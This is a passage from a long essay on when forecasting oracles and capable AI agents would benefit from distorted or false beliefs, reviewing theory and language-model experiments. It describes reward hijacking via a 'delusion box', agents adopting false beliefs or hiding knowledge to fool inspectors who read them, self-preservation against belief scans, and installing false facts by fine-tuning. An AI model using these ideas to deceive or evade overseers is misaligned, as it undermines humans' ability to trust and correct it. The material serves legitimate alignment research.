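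Collecting data on what happens when a forecast is not acted on means that somebody goes without its benefit. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a hospital can collect such data by withholding recommended treatment from some patients, which raises ethical problems. Deliberately ignoring disaster warnings to test their accuracy would be even worse.

Another proposal is to ask an expert for a conditional forecast for each available action, then choose the action with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that proper scoring rules can fail here too. Suppose treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B works 10% of the time. The doctor will use whichever has the higher forecast, and the expert receives a Brier score for that treatment only. If the expert is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the expected score is 0.24. If the expert says that A never works and B works 10% of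 the time, the doctor chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never tested and the expected score improves to 0.09.

The doctor could fix this by sometimes choosing the treatment at random, so that either forecast might be tested, but some patients would then get the worse treatment. The doctor could instead use a scoring rule that gives the expert a stake in the patient's recovery. Oesterheld and colleagues cite work showing that the rule has to match the decision-maker's aims in some such way. That may suit a human consultant, but in an oracle it brings back the interest in outcomes that the designers wanted to avoid.

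Designers could instead train the system towards fixed points. At each step they would treat the latest outcome as given and adjust the forecast to match it, without rewarding the system for changing the outcome. Repeated retraining does this, as does a version that makes small adjustments. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market would give nearly accurate forecasts if each trader had little effect on the price. They think an AI system trained this way could be safer, because its forecasts would be honest and it wouldn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal.

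But then the choice depends on accidents such as the starting forecast. In the bank example, retraining leads from 0.5 down to 0.1, but from 0.7 up to 0.9. Both results are accurate, but the second probably ruins the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a system only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point. The newspaper would first have to find out how its readers respond to forecasts to know that a question qualifies.

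## When a capable AI agent would prefer a distorted world model

A forecasting system that publishes a figure it knows to be wrong still needs an accurate model of its readers to choose that figure. Some writers on AI think nearly every capable agent needs accurate beliefs, whatever its goals. If so, an agent would prefer a distorted world model (one less accurate than its evidence and computing power allow) only in special circumstances.

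### The argument for accuracy

The argument comes mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and goes roughly as follows.

1. A capable agent takes the actions it believes are most likely to achieve its goals.
2. Whatever those goals are, more accurate beliefs usually lead to better choices.
3. A capable agent can work this out, and can often improve its beliefs by gathering evidence or changing its own software.
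4. Capable agents will therefore tend to seek accurate beliefs, whatever their goals.

The first step is close to how Omohundro (2008) describes any sophisticated AI system. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that better reasoning makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. He therefore expects many kinds of agent to want better reasoning and to value many kinds of information. Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that some philosophers explain reasons for belief in the same way, holding that believing what the evidence supports helps to achieve almost any goal.

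Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, also argues that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, and others could take its money at every move. Competitors only attack weaknesses they have found, but an AI system that can examine its own design has a reason to remove every weakness it has the resources to fix.

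*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem behind this argument doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become rational. Bostrom similarly argues that credences that break the rules of probability do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or that never bets. Consistent credences can also be inaccurate. A photographer who is certain that every Sunday will be sunny may have consistent credences, but he will still make many wasted trips.

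The argument for accuracy therefore depends mostly on its second step, which is supported by the proof that free information can't hurt. But Bostrom warns in a note that this result relies on assumptions that often fail in the real world, including that knowledge has no final value and that agents aren't transparent to other agents.

Bostrom also gives more ordinary reasons for knowing less. Learning takes time and storage, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need much knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Bostrom thinks these reasons would matter little to an agent that had very ambitious goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, because better reasoning might let it shape the whole future. Once it had no rivals, it would also have less reason to worry about who could read its beliefs.

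### Whether agents would pursue better reasoning

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that most agents would try to improve their reasoning, because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to try to become one. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to make itself cleverer.

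Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents its desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out. For any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When it has three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose one with predictable results. In one illustration with three actions, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia can't easily predict what it would choose after becoming cleverer, so the tendency toward predictable results, if anything, makes it less likely to improve its own reasoning.

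This is a good reason not to assume that every capable agent will keep improving itself, but a weaker reason to expect agents with inaccurate beliefs. Sia's random desires cover everything about the world, including whether it improved itself, so it is as likely to dislike self-improvement for its own sake as to like it. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist has no such dislike, and the proof about free information applies to it wherever the proof's assumptions hold. Developers also train AI systems for particular tasks, which may give them desires that are far from random. Gallow calls this a fair concern but sets it aside. An agent may also decline to become cleverer without wanting to make its present beliefs worse.

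### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment responds to its actions. The agent must therefore contain that information, even if its designers never gave it a world model. This result doesn't depend on what agents would choose to learn.

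The theorem makes three assumptions.

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It has at least two actions, and it can get from any situation to any other. The chance that an action leads from one situation to another never changes.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
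- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The observer learns about the environment by giving the agent goals with two alternatives. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The observer asks the robot to push the door ten times and succeed in one of two ways, by getting it to open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move must show which result it is aiming for.

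If r is 6, "at most 6" has a 35% chance and "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect robot aims for more than 6. If r is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it aims for at most 7. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, this range would be only about one percentage point wide. The estimate is rougher if the robot is less competent. A robot that only has to succeed half as often as the best possible robot might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

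By repeating this for every action in every situation, the observer can build a complete model. If P is the true chance of some result, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this limit for the sticky door, where P is 0.7.

| Goal depth | Success rate, compared with the best possible agent | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
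| 11 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 101 | 100% | 0.065 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.092 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.065 |

An agent that handles very long goals badly must therefore contain as good a model as one that handles shorter goals perfectly. But the limit on the model's error is loose for rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 tries, the model of a perfect agent with a goal depth of 101 could be off by up to 0.0045, more than four times the event's true probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about the event.

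Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, but the environment was tiny compared with those commercial AI systems deal with.

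### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem has no useful implications for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing about the probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A program that sorts parcels one at a time could sort them perfectly even if its probabilities were badly wrong.

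If two features of the environment change in the same step, even a general agent may predict them correctly without knowing which causes the other. The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, and it doesn't show that an agent uses the model its choices reveal.

More importantly for false beliefs, the theorem assumes that an action's results depend only on the situation and the action. It doesn't cover environments that respond to the agent's beliefs, as player 1 responds to what player 2 knows in Osborne's game. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a very capable agent would benefit from a distorted model if others can read that model.

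When the assumptions hold, the theorem limits how distorted a model can be. Richens and colleagues describe a second version, in which the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, right or wrong. Asking the agent the same questions then reveals its own model, with the same limit on the error. If a robot is competent by both standards, its answers must fit both the real door and the door in its model. With perfect competence and a goal depth of 101, its own estimate can differ from the true value of 0.7 by at most about 0.13. The robot's model could be further from the truth only about matters that didn't affect these goals, or if the robot didn't act on it.

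### False observations and false beliefs

An agent might falsify its own observations without believing anything false. In 2011 the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. They argued that an agent trying to maximise its reward would use the box to produce whatever observations earned the most reward. An agent with a goal about what it observes, or one that only wanted to predict its observations correctly, would also use the box. An agent seeking knowledge would not, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the world.

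Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean room. Cleaning earns the point 80% of the time, but taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens earns it every time. The robot needs accurate beliefs about its camera to predict this. Afterwards it can still be 95% confident that the room is dirty, because it remembers the photograph. But it has lost a source of evidence, which may matter if someone is coming to switch it off. A capable robot might therefore keep a second camera uncovered.

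The robot would have a reason to believe something false only if its goal concerned its own beliefs. Suppose it earned points for having a high credence that the room is clean. The photograph wouldn't be enough, because the robot would know it was a trick. It would also have to erase its memory of taping up the photograph, or else change the credence directly.

| What earns the points | Would a false picture help? | Would a false belief help? |
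| --- | --- | --- |
| The room is clean | No | No |
| The camera shows a clean room | Yes | No |
| The robot is confident that the room is clean | Only if it forgets the trick | Yes |

Bill Hibbard replied in 2012 that designers can avoid the problem by making the agent's goal depend on its model of the world instead of its observations. The agent uses its observations to infer how the environment works and what state the environment is in. It then judges each plan by the state its model predicts will result. A robot built this way predicts that using the photograph would leave the room dirty, so it prefers to clean.

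Omohundro makes the same distinction with a chess program. If its goal is to maximise an internal count of its wins, it can just increase the count, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win games. His 2008 paper *Basic AI Drives* predicts that almost all self-improving systems will protect the parts that measure their success from corruption. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly distinguishes systems that only maximise reward, and may hijack it, from future systems that value states of affairs.

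Hibbard's approach also discourages the robot from editing its beliefs, because its present model predicts that the edit would leave the room just as dirty, however clean the robot then believed it to be. This works only if the present model can distinguish a clean room from a picture of one. The designers also have to define "clean" in terms of what the model represents, which may be hard if the robot learned the model itself.

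### When others can inspect the agent

An AI system may be more transparent than a person, because others can copy it, test the copy in thousands of situations and examine its code. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with pointing out that an agent could use this transparency by giving itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then showing others the change. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let possible partners check that it has done so. Both methods change what the agent wants without requiring it to believe anything false.

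A capable agent would therefore prefer a false belief only if it were better than other ways of getting the same benefit. Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a factory, and the supplier's software can inspect the agent. The factory needs the parts by Friday, and the supplier will charge more if it discovers this. If the agent believed that the factory could wait a month, it would pay £30,000 less. But the agent also schedules the factory's work, and the false belief would leave machines idle, at a loss of £20,000.

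The factory could instead bind the agent publicly to a maximum price. Suppose this lowers the price by the same £30,000 but loses £5,000 on average, because the limit occasionally blocks a worthwhile purchase. The table compares these methods with two others, using invented figures in thousands of pounds.

| Method | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believing that the factory can wait | 30 | 20 | 10 |
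| Binding price limit | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Keeping the deadline from the part of the agent that negotiates | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Acting as if the factory could wait, with a 10% chance of fooling the supplier | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The false belief is better than doing nothing, but the price limit is better still. The limit works only if the supplier believes it is binding. If the chance that the supplier believes this is 40%, the limit is worth £7,000 on average (0.4 × 30 − 5, in thousands of pounds), so the false belief is the better choice. The two are equally good if the chance is 50%.

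Strategic ignorance can be limited to one component of an agent. Here, only the scheduler has access to the Friday deadline, and the agent loses £8,000 because the negotiator sometimes holds out too long. This method fails if the supplier can also inspect the scheduler, or knows that the scheduler will step in on Thursday. It also fails if the negotiator can infer the deadline from other information it needs, such as how many parts are left.

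Pretending that the factory could wait is almost useless against a supplier who can inspect the agent. It would gain £29,000 and be the best method against a supplier who can't inspect the agent and is always fooled. So an agent can usually pretend when nobody can read it, and can often prove that it is committed when others can read it well. A false belief has the advantage mainly when others can read the agent's beliefs but can't check its commitments.

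A temporary false belief might be more profitable. If the agent could restore its accurate beliefs as soon as the supplier signed, the loss might fall from £20,000 to £4,000, for a net gain of £26,000. An AI system could do this more easily than a person by saving a copy of those beliefs. But something has to trigger the restoration, and a supplier who found the copy would know what the factory really needed. The agent would also have to avoid the production schedule until its beliefs were restored, or it would soon discover its mistake.

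### When the agent cannot trust its later choices

An agent may also want to avoid information that it expects to use badly by its present standards. Gallow illustrates this with a problem he calls Pay for Ignorance. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, some people analysed its program and predicted whether it would give them one paperclip at the end of today's game. If they predicted that it would, they put 100 paperclips in its account. Sia knows that their predictions are never wrong.

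Before the final choice, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. Gallow supposes that it follows evidential decision theory, which means choosing the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it gives up the one paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. If it knows the prediction, it would learn nothing new by giving up a paperclip and would just lose one, so it refuses, as the analysts would have predicted.

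| What Sia does | Paperclips it ends up with |
| --- | --- |
| Pays 90 not to hear the prediction, then gives up 1 | 9 |
| Hears the prediction, then refuses to give up 1 | 0 |
| Hears the prediction, then gives up 1 anyway | 99 |

An agent that expects to reconsider its plan later can't rely on itself to follow the third plan, so it pays 90 to remain ignorant. A "resolute" agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so it hears the prediction and still ends up with 99. Gallow adds that an agent could get the same result by binding its future self, as Odysseus did. Ignorance is worth 9 to Sia, but being able to keep to a plan would be worth much more.

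Researchers who study AI decision-making have a more general version of this idea, called updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations, even if it never made a plan. Suppose Sia first encountered the problem after hearing the prediction. A resolute agent would have no earlier plan to keep and would refuse to give up the paperclip, but an updateless agent would give it up. The updateless agent can still adjust its credences when it learns what the analysts predicted, but it doesn't let that knowledge change its policy.

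This keeps the agent's world model accurate, but Parfit could object, as he did to Gauthier, that giving up the paperclip achieves nothing by the time the agent does it. The agent also has to judge policies by its early credences, which may be poor, and it may not have foreseen the situation it ends up in. Two agents that settle their policies this way could also clash, as in a commitment race.

In a related example from Bostrom, an agent that follows evidential decision theory might change its goals to become more altruistic towards similar agents elsewhere, because this would be evidence that they had done the same for it. Bostrom points out that the agent could get an equivalent result by choosing, at each moment, as if it had those goals. Likewise, when others respond only to what an agent does, it can act as if it held a false belief instead of adopting one.

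### When no substitute would work

All of these substitutes change what an agent does or will do while leaving at least part of it with accurate beliefs. They fail when the benefit comes from the belief itself. Pretending to be confident can't earn points for the robot that is rewarded for its confidence, or win Alice her promotion in Greaves's Promotion case.

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse, and an insurer that can read the agent's credences charges £30,000 less if the agent's credence in a fire this year is below 1%. The agent's evidence supports 3%. If the agent lowered its credence to 0.5%, it would get the discount but skip safety checks, which would lose £20,000 on average, leaving an average net gain of £10,000. Committing to behave as if the risk were 0.5% would lose the same £20,000 and earn no discount. Hiding the 3% estimate from one component wouldn't earn the discount either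 if the insurer reads the whole system.

The agent could still reduce the damage by first committing to carry out the safety checks whatever it believed. It could then lower its credence without skipping them. A commitment can therefore make a false belief less harmful, as well as replace it.

The insurer loses money if warehouses burn down more often than their agents expect, so it has a reason to stop this, which it can do by estimating the risk from its own records. Gains like these will therefore probably last only while the people who read the agent's beliefs trust them too much.

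The benefits of distorted beliefs could last longer if the people inspecting an agent's beliefs cared about them for their own sake. Bostrom observes that people often have to satisfy others' preferences about what they believe, and that this can matter more to them than knowing a little more. An AI agent could be in the same position if, for example, a ruler scanned his government's AI systems and deleted any that doubted he would win the war. Evidence that the remaining systems' beliefs were wrong wouldn't make him stop scanning, because he wouldn't be using those beliefs to estimate his chances.

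An agent in this position would have to weigh its survival against everything else it uses the belief for. A system that runs the national library would lose almost nothing by being certain of victory, but one that plans the army's supplies would make worse decisions every day.

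## Distorted beliefs in current language models

A ruler could try to find out whether a language model doubted his victory by asking it, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, watching what it does, or examining its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). None of these methods alone would show what the model believes.

A model may say that victory is certain because training rewarded it for saying so. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) point out in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Its actions don't show whether it believes the claim either, since a model can plan for victory without believing it will win.

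Researchers often interpret a model's activations by training a probe, a small program that uses the activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is processing a true statement. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe may distinguish false claims from true ones by an irrelevant feature, such as unusual wording in the text that taught the model the false claims. They therefore combine three tests of belief, which check whether the model uses a claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents other things it knows.

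### Reasoning towards a suggested answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. They asked each question once without a hint and once for each option with a hint towards that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a hidden label marking one option as correct. If a model chose A without a hint but B after a hint towards B, they classed its reasoning as motivated. The written reasoning often argued for B without mentioning the hint.

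Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could partly predict whether it would switch to a hinted answer. Given one case where the model would switch and one where it wouldn't, a probe scored the first higher 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, questions and hint, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the reasoning was complete, probes were better than another language model, GPT-5-nano, at telling whether the hint had changed the answer, even though GPT-5-nano could read all of the reasoning.

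Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the option named in the hint. In one set of tests on Qwen, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the written reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. This suggests that the model returns to the hint as it approaches an answer. But a probe could often identify the hinted option even when the model rejected it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that the hint determined the answer.

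The experimenters supplied these hints, and the models' tendency to follow them presumably came from training. Training can also produce slanted reasoning without a hint. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that when a model's later instructions contained principles that conflicted with its reward training, the model increasingly reinterpreted those principles to justify what training had rewarded.

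### Distorted beliefs or distorted justifications

Howe and Carroll define motivated reasoning as working towards a predetermined outcome, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written reasoning doesn't record how the model reached its answer. A model whose reasoning is unfaithful might represent A as correct while arguing for B, much as a barrister can defend a client she thinks is guilty. If the reasoning is faithful but motivated, the model reached its conclusion through the slanted argument, and the conclusion may be a distorted belief.

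Mirtaheri and Belkin's results don't show which of these happened, because their probes detect the hint's influence, not whether the model represents B as true. Changing an answer after a hint can also be reasonable. A student who hears that an expert chose B has some evidence for B. If she leaves the expert out of her explanation, her justification is misleading, but her belief may be sound. Their definition of motivated reasoning also doesn't require the model to gain anything by believing B. So the experiment is good evidence that models give distorted justifications, but only weak evidence that their beliefs are distorted.

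A better test would remove the hint and check whether the model still relied on B in a different task. Slocum and colleagues ran tests like this on false beliefs they had installed in the model.

### False facts installed by developers

Slocum and colleagues' most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, and developers then train the target model further on them. The researchers used this method to install 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which would be higher if its ovens ran hotter.

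The fine-tuned models generally used the false claims in such tasks. Models that had only received a persuasive instruction to believe the claims also used them, but often gave them up when another model argued against them. The fine-tuned models kept most of their false beliefs through four rounds of argument, and also when warned that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In a test on another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

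Claims that contradicted basic knowledge took hold less firmly. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find the errors in a passage. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in activations when they installed 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Developers can therefore install a false belief most firmly where little of what the model has already learned conflicts with it.

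Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document, and tested it on new claims. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. However, when a user twice told the trained model that it was wrong, it gave up the new claims more readily than a model fine-tuned on one claim would.

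Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. Its scores improved, but it may only have learned not to mention the source. Training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes a high score much weaker evidence of belief. They therefore also translated the model's activations into words and looked for ones such as "false" and "wrong". These appeared about as rarely for the installed claims as for true ones. This makes it less likely that the model was privately rejecting the claims, though a list of words might miss some forms of doubt.

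Developers create these false beliefs deliberately and receive any benefit. For example, they may want to see how a model behaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. But Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Their own method largely avoided this, but in early trials it wasn't clearly better than ordinary instructions at changing whether a model acted as if it was being tested.

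### What models say about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine sets of tests on twelve models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately. In one set, a user objected to a model's correct answers, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned them in each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between various predictions and a model's actual behaviour (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship).

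| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

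A model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants usually behave, and that their training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. Larger models didn't do detectably better.

When models had only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower if asked about "you" than if asked about AI agents in general. This resembles people's positive illusions, but it may be a bias in what models report rather than in what they believe. On one set of tests, models consistently denied that they or any other named model would misbehave, yet their answers about AI agents in general still partly reflected which situations were risky. A flattering self-description might help persuade users that a model is safe,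 as Trivers's hypothesis would suggest for a person. But the experiment doesn't show that the bias arose for this reason, and training models to avoid harmful statements could also produce it.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of self-knowledge. Fine-tuning raised models' average harmfulness score from 0.07 to 0.71 in one version of the experiment and to 0.39 in another, and further training then reversed the change. The models' self-assessments closely followed their behaviour in both directions. The two results are compatible, since a model might detect a large change in its general behaviour without being able to identify which situations will lead it to misbehave. The training may instead have changed how models answered all questions, including those about themselves,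 without giving them any self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Each became better at predicting its own tendency to agree, the trait it was trained on. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. The improvement didn't extend to most other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed the trait, by 0.27 for Llama and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the records were partly out of date by the end of training. Developers would therefore face a search for a fixed point similar to the one in forecasting a bank run, although here the training rather than the prediction changes the outcome. They would have to measure the model again after each round of training until its behaviour stopped changing.

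### Whether stories about AI fulfil themselves

If models learn how to behave as AI assistants partly from what people write about AI, text about misbehaving AI systems might lead them to misbehave. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. The extra documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text and described AI systems in situations like those in some of the dilemmas. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

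| Training text | Misaligned choices on questions the extra documents covered | Misaligned choices on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to questions they didn't cover and largely survived the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. The evidence that stories of misbehaviour cause misbehaviour is more mixed. Removing ordinary discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices, but adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them by only 6 points, and not at all on questions the documents didn't cover. After the later training, the model that had read those documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained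 on ordinary text. But the harmful effect lasted when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of the original training. They did only one training run for each mixture, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A model that behaves well as an assistant because it expects AI assistants to behave well resembles the job applicant whose confidence gets her the job. Its expectation is correct, so it isn't a distorted belief. The model may instead have no such expectation and imitate the choices in the documents. Either way, the influence comes from training, and only the extra documents and the filtering were designed to change the model's behaviour.

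### False notes in an agent's memory

Some AI agents can write down what they learn and read it later. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task. The software cleared each agent's working context every hour, so the agent kept only what it had saved in its memory files.

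The notes usually helped. When Cloos and colleagues later asked the agents to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the agents averaged 10.3, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty memories. But one agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

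The experiment changed only the notes, so it provides unusually direct evidence that a false belief, or at least a false record that the agent relied on, affected its behavior. Nobody designed the error, and it didn't benefit the agent or anyone else. It may have lasted for the same reason as the tribe's belief in its ritual, since an agent that always throws blocks never finds out that placing them works. Another agent had recorded that it couldn't place a rock, but discovered its mistake when it happened to try again.

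An accurate note could also do harm if the agent used it badly. One agent had correctly learned that it could throw a block higher by jumping first. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the highest point, but it got more objects there when it could use any method. Cloos and colleagues think it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

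None of these experiments shows a model choosing a false belief for its benefits. A good test could use an agent with a memory file, because the agent could write a false note, lose its working context and later rely on the note, like the official who falsified her diary. Researchers could have it negotiate with a partner and compare how often it wrote false notes when the partner could and couldn't read the file. They would also have to check that the agent later acted on the note when the partner wasn't involved, because it might have left itself a clue that the note was a trick.
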